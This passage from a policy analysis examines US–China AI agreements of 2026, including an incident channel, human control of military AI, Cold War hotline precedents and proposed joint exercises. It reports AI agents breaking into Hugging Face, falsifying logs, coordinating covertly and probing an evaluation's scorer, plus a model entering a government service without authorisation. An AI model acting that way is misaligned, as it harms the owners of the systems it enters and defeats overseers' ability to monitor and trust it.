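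Another explanation is that the promise was easy to make. Before the San Francisco summit, a former American official said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that any agreement with the Chinese would be "low-hanging fruit", and other experts named nuclear command as a likely subject. Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Writing about the agreement in his January 2026 essay, he said that there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit with the Chinese government. A month later, in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), he called it "relatively low hanging fruit".

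Both descriptions make sense if China conceded little militarily but something diplomatically. It did not have to give up any known weapon or plan, but it did have to make a joint statement about nuclear weapons with the United States. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) describes China's reported resistance to nuclear arms talks in the months before the statement.

Unofficial talks may have made the statement easier to reach by lowering the diplomatic risk. Over five years, Chinese experts had heard Americans propose the same limited principle without attaching further demands, and they could have told officials that the proposal was probably not a trap. This is the dialogue's most plausible contribution, but the public evidence does not show that the statement depended on the talks.

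Each government has since returned to its own wording. The Arms Control Association quotes a Chinese white paper of November 2025 as saying that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and keep weapons systems under control. In May 2026, the Trump administration repeated the broader American promise of human involvement, which also covers actions that inform the president's decisions. The Lima statement apparently recorded what the two policies had in common without changing either.

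#### How much the games added

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks included discussions, memos, a glossary and games, so an argument for exercises needs evidence about the games specifically. The best evidence is Jacquelyn Schneider's early hypothetical that combined AI with nuclear use, which may have helped make it possible to discuss the subject.

No participant has publicly traced the Lima principle to a scenario, and people can see the case for it without playing through one. Games are more useful when the outcome surprises participants, as when players in the Green-Land exercise realised that nobody would believe an honest explanation. The later and fuller Brookings–Tsinghua games were about accidents in conventional war, which the Lima statement does not cover.

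Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation has funded the dialogue, said on the Brookings panel that the progress on human control came from publishing the glossary. But the American list first appeared when the official negotiation was already well under way, and its first terms dealt with weapons and autonomy in general. That makes the glossary an unlikely source for a sentence about nuclear decisions, though it may have prevented confusion among the experts.

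### The incident channel

Experts also suggested an incident channel before governments adopted the idea. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua included a way to communicate about incidents in her proposals of May 2026. On 3 September, about three weeks before the two governments announced the channel, she suggested starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis system.

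Her reasoning resembles the lesson of the accident games. She warned that a false alarm or an unintended cyber operation could look like an attack, and that governments might have little time to tell the difference. But her example was a real incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face, rather than an exercise. She pointed out that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai had helped to contain the escaped OpenAI agent.

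It is harder to show that the players had access to the people who negotiated the channel. Scott Bessent, He Lifeng and their trade teams negotiated it, while most Track 2 participants come from foreign policy and the military. Bessent also seems to have taken an interest in AI risks before July. The Institute for Security and Technology mentions an April 2026 newspaper profile of him that described a standing effort in the administration to monitor these risks, including runaway systems.

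The agreed text is short. It promises a channel, which anyone worried about accidents might propose, but omits the Green-Land exercise's more specific lesson that openness about testing has to come before an accident. Bessent came closer to that lesson in his November speech, but he was talking about commercial models. Testing those before release was already a familiar policy, so the idea need not have come from an exercise.

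#### Real incidents and the need for a result

The July break-in is more likely than the joint games to have led to the agreement. Both governments knew about it, it came two months before the agreement, and it is the kind of event the channel is for. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger for a notification would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online systems without permission. The break-in fits that description well, but none of the joint games that participants have made public does. Those games usually involve weapons failing.

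But the presidents had already decided in May, before the break-in, to hold AI talks. On a Brookings podcast recorded in Geneva that summer, Ryan Hass said that Trump and Xi had announced the talks knowing they would soon meet again in Washington, which created an expectation of progress. He said their officials therefore had to find something to announce in September.

*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists the channel in a package with lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese plans to buy American coal. The channel was a convenient choice because it did not require either country to slow down. The day after the White House published the package, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to others, CBS News reported.

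The agreement most likely came about because the two governments needed a result from the summit, the July incidents made an incident channel the obvious choice, and experts had a design ready. Exercises may have influenced those experts, but any effect on the agreement was indirect, and nobody has documented it.

At the same summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News. This agreement is closer to the subject of the joint games, which were mostly about military accidents, and their lessons would be more useful there than in a channel run by trade officials. But the Chinese statement was only a page long and gave few details, and the two militaries had reasons to want such an arrangement before anyone worried about AI, because their ships and aircraft have had dangerous encounters for decades.

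### The Shenzhen understanding

The Shenzhen meeting has no published joint text to compare with the exercises. Bessent's description, that humans should take part in military decisions, resembles what players in the Brookings–Tsinghua games said repeatedly. But the idea may not have come from the games, because the Pentagon had defined a human "in the loop" of a weapon in 2012, seven years before that dialogue began.

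An even closer source for Xi's remark to Trump in Shenzhen is a public speech he gave four months earlier, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In the speech, which Xiao quotes, he urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xinhua reported that he said nearly the same thing to Trump.

The July break-in is also a weaker explanation here than summit politics, since the escaped agents were not weapons. The Straits Times reports that the two presidents were friendly in Shenzhen despite new friction over AI chips. A general statement about human control is easy to agree on because neither president has to change a policy to make it.

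### Subjects on which governments have not agreed

Looking only at agreements makes exercises seem more successful than they are. The two military dialogues have covered many subjects, most of which have not yet led to an official agreement.

| Subject of the unofficial work | How the experts approached it | What the governments have announced |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Discussion and an early hypothetical | The Lima statement |
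| Accidents with AI-guided conventional weapons | Role-play in both dialogues | A planned memorandum on military crises, with few details |
| Testing military AI and investigating accidents | Role-play and draft standards | Nothing specific |
| Rules for using autonomous weapons | A draft voluntary code, from about 2020 | No joint text, only Bessent's account of Shenzhen |
| Definitions of AI terms | Glossaries | No shared definitions |
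| Disinformation produced with AI | Hypotheticals | Nothing specific |

The clearest success is on nuclear use, where the United States had already made the promise on its own. Exercises were more prominent in the work on conventional military accidents and weapons testing, where the governments have announced little. One reason may be that agreements on those subjects would require more of each government. A standard for testing weapons, unlike the Lima sentence, would oblige each military to reveal how its own systems perform.

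Some of this work is recent, and the five original nuclear powers took ten years to agree on a glossary, so the lack of an agreement by 2026 does not rule out a later one. On the other hand, the table leaves out any private exercise that produced no results, because its organisers would have had no reason to publicise it.

Good access is not enough either, since the senior officials who played the Sigma games recommended escalation in Vietnam anyway.

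### Ronald Reagan and the exercises of 1982 and 1983

Advocates of exercises often cite Ronald Reagan. In March 1982, he watched part of an exercise called Ivy League, in which a simulated Soviet attack wiped out the United States on a map in less than an hour. In June 1983, his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, secretly took part in a war game called Proud Prophet, in which limited nuclear strikes escalated into an all-out exchange. By January 1984, Reagan was speaking about the Soviet Union in much more conciliatory terms. In 1987, he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles.

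Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, took place in November 1983, between Proud Prophet and that speech. According to Brookings, NATO forces loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft, and Soviet intelligence could not tell that they were fake. The Soviets prepared real warheads in response. Leonard Perroots, an American general, realised what was happening and advised his superiors not to do the same. The Soviet misreading of the exercise created a real danger, though it may also have taught Reagan that Soviet leaders feared an American attack.

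Historians generally accept that Reagan detested nuclear weapons and that around this time he came to believe the Soviet fear was genuine. Beth Fischer has argued that his policy changed because of Able Archer and the other shocks of that autumn, including *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that left him depressed. Other historians reply that his secretary of state, George Shultz, had been pushing for talks since early 1983, and that little came of the new tone until Gorbachev took power in 1985. Simon Miles has questioned whether the Soviet leadership feared an imminent attack at all, although an official American review in 1990 took the danger seriously.

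Reagan watched in person, so the exercises reached the decision-maker directly. But they did not supply the central idea of the INF Treaty, because he had proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, four months before the Ivy League exercise. At most, they made him keener on an agreement he had already offered.

### Pugwash and missile defence

The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. At a meeting in India in early 1964, two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence. They argued that if one country built missile defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them, leaving both less safe.

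Many people at the time found this hard to accept, because shooting down a missile looks harmless. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin rejected it and said defensive weapons were moral. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences.

This is stronger evidence than Lima that unofficial talks can lead to agreements. The scientists' paper came eight years before the treaty, some of the Soviet participants had good connections in Moscow, and the treaty rests on the argument they had heard. The Soviet government also came to accept a point it had disputed, whereas China is not known to have defended letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

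Scholars disagree about how much the scientists mattered. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives these contacts considerable credit for the change in Soviet thinking. But the Soviet leadership had other reasons to sign. Its defences around Moscow were expensive and did not work well. In 1969 the American Senate narrowly allowed a missile defence system to go ahead, so a treaty would restrain a real American programme. The Soviet Union was also catching up in long-range missiles and could negotiate as an equal. The scientists may have persuaded their leaders, or may only have given them a respectable argument for a treaty the leaders had come to want for other reasons.

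The Pugwash conferences relied on papers and conversation, so their success is not evidence that role-play leads to agreements. The memos on how AI fails are the part of the US–China dialogues that most resembles Pugwash.

The balance of power is different as well. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* argues that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating limits while it is behind, and draws a parallel with AI. On that view, even if Chinese experts accepted every argument the Americans made, their government would still wait to negotiate until it had caught up.

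## What it would take to make the agreements work

The last premise in the argument for simulation exercises is that shared beliefs are enough to make agreement possible. Two results of the 2026 summits test that premise. The governments have promised a channel for AI incidents and, by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account, their presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions. Neither government openly opposes either idea, so if shared beliefs were enough, the two sides would only have to write down the terms.

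### The parts of an incident channel

An alert about an American company's AI agent has to pass through several people in both countries. An engineer notices a problem, and the company tells the government. An official decides whether the problem is serious enough to mention to China. A duty officer writes the message, and a counterpart in Beijing reads it, answers it and takes it to somebody with the authority to act.

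The weakest point in these agreements is probably the flow of information from AI companies to their own governments. A state that gives notice of a missile test owns the missile, but Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that private companies hold the corresponding information about AI. Al-Sayed, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, adds that federal rules only encourage companies to share their models with the government. Some recent break-ins became known only because the companies themselves reported them.

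*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries for ways to close this gap. A government can require reports of incidents above a set threshold and accept voluntary reports of the rest, including near misses. In aviation, airlines must report accidents, and pilots can report near misses in confidence to a programme run by NASA. A near miss in AI might be an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails. The American government would learn from such a report which systems to watch, and it would not need to tell China about the incident.

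The two governments must then agree on which incidents count. The trigger Paul Triolo considers likely, an AI agent getting into online systems without permission, would be a low threshold. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* also sets a high threshold, defining an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response.

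An agent that spends a week reading files in a Chinese port's computers and damages nothing would trigger an alert under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under the other two. Chinese officials could easily mistake that intrusion for preparation for war, so the risk of misreading may be a better test than the amount of damage. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes the September proposal in roughly those terms, with notifications that could cover rogue AI anywhere in the world and actions by an autonomous system that the other side might mistake for an attack.

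Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests leading companies' models before release. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which assesses Chinese models. This would move the channel away from Bessent and He Lifeng, whose trade teams negotiated it. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political quarrels may disrupt military contacts first. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University instead wants a dedicated military hotline, because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for humans to step in. Both concerns are reasonable, since a military hotline doesn't work if one side won't answer it, and a civilian office has no authority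 to order a navy to hold its fire.

The message itself should be plain and use the same form every time, so that the reader doesn't have to guess at its tone. Elmgren and Koh would build the form from existing classifications of AI incidents. In an invented example, the completed form might read: AI agent under test by an American company; entered a port authority's servers on 3 March; no government order; still active; company has cut its network access; confidence moderate; next message within six hours.

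Even on a form this short, describing how the agent got in would give the recipient a working method of attack. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A workable rule might be to state which systems were affected and when, but leave out the method unless the agent is still using it against others.

Finally, each government has to answer the other's messages. Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel without enforceable commitments, which makes it easier to accept. But a government that sends a warning and gets no reply cannot tell whether the other side is calm, sceptical or preparing to retaliate. Both governments could easily promise to acknowledge every message within an hour, and the acknowledgement need not address the substance.

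Very little is public about how the warning channel would work. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, reports that Bessent promised a direct channel for either side to promptly warn the other about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Neither government is known to have published a message format, a rule on secrets or a promise to reply.

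Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains why political will does not fill such gaps. Without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through, an endorsement by leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". This counts against the fourth premise even where the two governments' interests barely conflict. Much of the remaining work is domestic, since a common understanding with China does not give an American agency the power to require a company to report.

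### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the Hugging Face platform. Both companies are American, so nobody had to alert China. The table lists what would have been due if the target had been a similar platform in Shanghai. The July dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

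| Date | What happened | What the channel could have carried |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked | An alert, but only if OpenAI had caught them in the act |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | A Chinese question and an American holding reply |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | The alert itself |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups published reports | Material for a joint review |

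The alert would have been due on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. It would have gone out that day only if OpenAI had been required to report a probable cause immediately, without waiting for proof. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. A federal rule with the same deadline would have let OpenAI wait until 4 August.

The days from 16 to 20 July would have been the most dangerous. If the Chinese government had found hundreds of agents in a national platform, hidden by falsified logs, it would have had good reason to suspect American intelligence. If it had asked over the channel, an American duty officer could honestly have said only that the US government did not know and was asking its companies. To follow up, the officer would need a contact on call at every leading laboratory and the authority to demand a check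 within hours.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated the episode and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Monitoring that caught this traffic early could have raised the alert more than a week earlier. METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. A Chinese official who first heard this explanation during a crisis would probably have found it absurd. Players in the Green-Land exercise similarly expected nobody to believe that an accident was genuine.

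The break-in would have met Triolo's threshold as soon as the first agent got in without permission, but it might not have met Chan's because it didn't close a hospital. A case in Australia raises the same problem. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a government service for Medicare statistics in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records were accessed. If the same thing had happened at a Chinese ministry, a threshold based on harm might not have required an alert.

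#### What silence would mean

A channel changes how officials interpret silence. Suppose Chinese officials discover an American agent in their networks and at first consider an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect the American government to send a notice after 80 percent of accidents and, as cover, a false notice after 20 percent of attacks. Receiving a notice should raise their estimate of the chance of an accident to 80 percent, while receiving none should lower it to 20 percent, making them more suspicious than they would have been without a channel.

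Suppose instead that companies report so slowly that a timely notice follows only 30 percent of accidents. If the Chinese officials know this, a notice raises their estimate of the chance that an incident was an accident only to 60 percent, and silence lowers it only to 47 percent. They learn little from the channel, but it does little damage. The worst case is when they believe a slow channel is fast, because they will take silence as a sign of guilt when the American government does not yet know about the accident. The two governments should therefore tell each other how quickly their companies must report, even if the answer is embarrassing.

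### What happened to earlier hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 because of similar fears. Miller (2020) describes an American working paper of December 1962 about war by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The paper warned that one side might mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate one and, in a crisis, respond rapidly and disproportionately. Ordinary diplomacy was too slow to prevent this. According to Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, the Soviet embassy in Washington was still sending its messages by telegraph runner.

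The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, during the Six-Day War. President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were heading to the scene to investigate. The Soviets might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. They could also check the message by watching where the aircraft went. An alert about an escaped AI agent would be harder to check, since much of the evidence would be on an American company's computers.

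The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, are a closer model for the AI channel. They exchange short, formatted notifications around the clock. Al-Sayed thinks such a format could force governments to start working out the technical and organisational questions behind it. But the centres' staff knew which messages to expect because treaties determined much of what the centres had to send, and the AI channel has no treaty.

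In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration first did so in October 2016, to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, which meant that a channel intended to prevent misunderstandings was being used to make accusations. Elmgren and Koh would avoid this by leaving clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels.

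Lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. According to Elmgren and Koh, hotline calls went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an air collision near Hainan Island in 2001. China left a separate defence line unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again during the balloon incident of 2023. That line also requires 48 hours' notice for a call. If an official had noticed the Hugging Face attack on the day it began and immediately requested a call, the call would have gone through on the day the attack ended.

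None of these failures seems to have come from a mistaken belief about the danger. Elmgren and Koh write that China's silence in 2022 was part of a broader signal of displeasure. A joint exercise might persuade Chinese officials that silence is risky, but a government that wants to show anger may accept the risk.

Godek and Elmgren are more encouraged by the two militaries' regular consultations on safety at sea, which began under a 1998 agreement. They think the consultations show that the two governments can sustain a dialogue if it is regular, narrow and useful to both. China cancelled those meetings too after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed only in 2024, so a regular schedule did not protect them from a quarrel over Taiwan.

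Routine use may still help a channel survive smaller disputes. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking". Elmgren and Koh also propose regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the line in use. Washington and Moscow have long tested their hotline every hour. If a duty officer in Beijing answers a test message every day, silence in a crisis would have to be deliberate rather than the result of confusion about who should reply.

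### Human control in three hard cases

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways. The strictest requires human involvement in any military decision that AI makes, and the loosest requires human involvement in launching a major military operation.

A missile that comes into view 25 kilometres from a warship arrives in 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, and in 25 seconds at 1,000 metres per second. Navies therefore use defences that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves once a human has switched them to automatic. The strictest version of an agreement would forbid this, which neither the US nor the Chinese navy is likely to accept. The loosest version would allow it, because firing at one missile is not a major operation, but if the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile near Taiwan, one shot could start a war. A better rule would say where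 and when a commander may switch the system to automatic.

One order to a drone swarm can cover many decisions. An officer might release 500 drones against air defences along a coast, and software would choose the targets for the next 40 minutes. The loosest version permits this because a human launched the operation. The American definition of meaningful human control in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary probably does not, because the officer cannot know enough about each target to judge whether the attack is lawful. Jiang wants the two countries to define that phrase together. Otherwise, he warns, they could use identical language to justify different degrees of autonomy. For a swarm, the definition would have to cover the area, the time limit, the types of target and what the drones do if jamming cuts them off from the officer.

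The question is becoming urgent. On 30 September, five days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). The same month, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, The Straits Times reports.

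A commander who approves whatever the system advises satisfies all three versions. If the system makes 200 recommendations an hour, the commander has 18 seconds for each. Even with more time, human involvement can provide little real oversight. Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* relays a CNN report that, in spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine open sources with secret intelligence about a Chinese ship. The chatbot's report wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were about to board the ship, with aircraft already in the air, when a closer review revealed the error.

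Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has an obvious interest in this story, but CNN did the reporting. An analyst used the chatbot and military personnel prepared the operation, so humans took part throughout. Under any version of Bessent's account of Shenzhen, they could have gone ahead. They stopped because somebody rechecked the evidence, which a rule about human involvement does not require.

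Two remedies address this problem more directly. CSIS proposes that governments test AI systems for problems such as a bias towards escalation and invented facts before using them to support military or crisis decisions. Two bills introduced by Senator Mark Kelly in June aim to preserve human judgement and skills as the American military adopts AI, according to Frudd, but Congress has not passed them. Better AI could make the problem harder, because a commander who knows that a system has been right 99 times in 100 needs a strong reason to overrule it. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* asks what happens when AI outperforms humans at tasks where governments have insisted on keeping a human in the loop.

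Melanie Sisson of Brookings would define the limit by target rather than by the size of the operation. She and Jiang give an American and a Chinese view in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants the two governments to rule out autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems and also to protect energy, finance and health care. These limits are clearer than the word "major" because planners can list the protected systems in advance.

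### What either side could check

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether a drone is set to wait for permission to fire. The same drone may be able to operate either way, and its owner can change the setting in minutes. Inspectors would therefore learn little in peacetime about what the drone will do in a war.

A weapon's hardware provides some evidence of whether a human must approve its attacks. A weapon without a radio link cannot receive approval after launch, though one with a link may still attack without it. Each military can also publish its rules, describe its testing and let observers watch an exercise. None of this proves that it will keep a promise, but it makes a secret policy of full autonomy harder to maintain, since thousands of soldiers would have to train under the published rules while preparing to follow different ones.

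Records could help after an incident. Each military could run its weapons' logs through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, and send the codes to the other side every day. The codes would reveal practically nothing about the logs. If one military later chose to release a log, the other could confirm that nobody had altered it since the code was sent, but not that it was accurate at that point. This limitation matters because AI agents have already falsified logs at Hugging Face.

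Limits on AI development may be easier to verify than limits on AI weapons, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check how the owner had used the chips. Inspectors would need access to chips in the rival's data centres, and a limit on computing power would still not restrict progress from better algorithms.

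The incident channel needs far less verification. A Chinese official who receives an alert can check whether there is an AI agent in the servers listed in it. The alert cannot prove that nobody sent the agent on purpose, but it is useful even to an official who suspects that someone did.

### Why the governments hold back

In the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao names verification and a lack of strategic trust among the obstacles to agreement on military AI. He thinks openness about nuclear weapons and other sensitive systems will be difficult in the near term, and would start with less sensitive subjects. The Lima statement avoided this problem because neither government's restraint depended on checking the other's, but this works only for restraints that each side already wants for its own reasons.

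An American lead in AI may help against a hostile Chinese model, but it offers no protection when an American company loses control of its own agents, and it may mean that such accidents happen in the United States first. Many in Washington nevertheless believe that the lead is the best protection. Bessent told CNBC after Shenzhen that "we must stay ahead", and Frudd reports that Trump said on the same day that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent also said that American laboratories had to remain at the frontier to defend the country against Chinese models, which he blamed for any AI-based attack that people see. He is wrong about the attacks, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models from the leading American company.

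Bessent said that keeping humans involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". The channel is also separate from competition, since telling China about an escaped agent does not give it a better model. But slowing development would affect competition, and Trump's remark suggests that he would regard a slowdown as a sacrifice.

The Chinese government resists proposals to slow AI development. Tom's Hardware reports Chinese suspicion that the United States could use a slowdown to hamper Chinese AI. That suspicion is understandable while the United States also restricts China's access to chips, but it applies less to an alert system, which doesn't require either country to stop anything. Elmgren and Koh see signs that the Chinese government wants to be prepared for its own reasons. Its 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics,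 and Xi has singled out loss of technological control as a concern.

Chip controls and accusations of model copying also make the talks harder because either government can delay progress on one subject to win concessions on another. Some have suggested that the United States ease chip controls if China accepts stronger safety measures. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thinks the United States should reject such a deal, as it did in 2024. The deal may also be worth less to China now than it was then. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is already allowed to buy, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, though China would presumably want more advanced chips.

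Elmgren and Koh think that the best protection against such bargaining is for both governments to be about equally worried about AI incidents. Neither would then gain by withholding cooperation, because it would put itself at risk. Of the proposals for the channel, this one gives the fourth premise the strongest support. But it depends on both governments staying about equally worried, and the quarrels of 1999, 2001 and 2022 show that a government may leave calls unanswered even when both sides have reason to fear an accident.

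### How much cooperation is possible

Chris McGuire doubts that the two governments can achieve much more than they did in September, because China still hopes to catch up with the United States. He does think dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure. His argument rests on the two countries' interests, so it would hold even if both sides had accurate beliefs. American politics seemed to support his argument in May 2026, when Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that formal talks with China on governing AI had almost no support among American policymakers. The two governments agreed to such talks within days, though only in a narrow form.

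Several authors accept most of McGuire's diagnosis but think narrow cooperation can still achieve something. Writing for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both countries' government agencies to meet often and share research on assessing models and reducing risks. Neither side could call this a bad deal, because neither would have to give anything up in return.

Singer would begin with how to test models for extreme risks. He compares this to crash tests for cars, except that developers keep changing a model after its release and users keep finding new things it can do. The two sides could discuss how to organise red teams, which look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave. He would not let them explain how they get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. He also wants to involve the companies,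 because they understand their systems best, and wants the government to keep their commercial interests in mind.

Sun and Xiao Qian, both of Tsinghua, go somewhat further on military matters. Sun would extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, which Track 2 experts could define first. Xiao wants confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber stability. She also asks the American government to stop treating China only as a rival in AI. That may be the hardest of her proposals to carry out, because it would require a change of attitude, not just a new procedure.

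#### The case for agreeing on pace

All these proposals are limited, because a channel carries news of an incident only after it has happened, and testing methods help only if developers take the time to use them. If the greatest danger is an AI system that nobody can stop, a prompt alert would help little. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Al-Sayed notes that the heads of other AI companies supported his call.

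The Intelligence Rising games offer some support for agreeing early, since early agreements often ended well and no team held back over safety at the last moment. If real governments behave similarly, the US and China need to agree on the pace of AI development before either is close to the goal, and a channel for alerts would not replace that agreement.

The United States and China would first have to decide what an equal slowdown is, and they could fail to do so even if they fully agreed about the danger. In an invented example, American companies have ten units of computing power for training and Chinese companies have two. If both countries accept a limit of two units, the United States gives up eight and China gives up nothing. If both cut their computing power by half, they are left with five and one, so the American advantage stays at five to one. Americans would call the first arrangement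 surrender, and Chinese officials would see the second as confirming their long-held suspicion of a trap.

Under a third arrangement, each country's developers would pause when a model showed a certain dangerous ability, such as copying itself to outside servers, and continue only after they had shown that they could contain it. American developers would probably stop first, because they are ahead, and their lead would shrink until they solved the problem or Chinese developers reached the same point. The loss would be real but limited, and a government that believed in the danger might accept it, though it would still need some way to know that its rival had stopped.

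For now, Trump leaves little room for an agreement on this scale. After Shenzhen he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. Supporters of a larger agreement can still hope that narrow steps lead there. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

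The Cold War offers a partial precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water that August. They had been negotiating over tests for years, so the hotline did not cause the treaty. Both understood the danger of the weapons, but they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Their shared beliefs led to agreement only where they could verify compliance, and the arms race continued with underground tests.

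### Rehearsing the channel

A joint exercise could test the incident channel before anyone needs it. In May 2026, before the governments had promised the channel, Xiao suggested joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI risks. Sun has proposed joint crisis simulations. Nobody appears to have publicly proposed a joint exercise for the channel. Godek and Elmgren propose four functions for a standing dialogue, none of which is rehearsal.

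SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes an exercise that Americans held without China. CSIS hosted it in July 2026, and members and staff of two congressional committees responded to suspected Chinese attacks on ports, railways and airports during a crisis over Taiwan. They had to set priorities for defending networks and judge the risk of escalation. A joint exercise could also let participants practise asking China about the attacks and deciding whether to believe the answer, which the Americans could not do alone.

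The players should be the duty officers who would do the work, with an engineer from an AI company in each country. The organisers could use the July incident as the script and move the target to Shanghai. On the first day, the Chinese team sees only an intrusion, and the American team knows nothing. On the sixth, the Chinese team asks whether the agents are American. On the tenth, the American company's engineer tells the American officer that they probably are. The organisers record how long each message takes, whether the reader understands it correctly, and how likely the Chinese team thinks an attack is before and after each message.

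In some rounds, the intrusion should be deliberate and the American team should send a false notice, so that the players don't learn to believe every message. They should also swap sides, with an escaped Chinese AI agent in an American hospital. One round could take place during a week of invented disputes over Taiwan and chip controls, to test whether the Chinese officer is still allowed to answer and the American officer is still allowed to admit a mistake.

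An exercise like this needs less evidence to be useful than one meant to change minds. If nobody has the home telephone number of the right person at the company, a single run is enough to show the American officer that, and both governments can fix the problem without trusting each other any more than before. The invented facts also protect secrets, but the delays would be real, and each side might hesitate to show the other how slow it is. The two governments could begin with a smaller exercise in which one duty officer sends the word "test" at an hour neither side has announced, and both sides record how long the answer takes.
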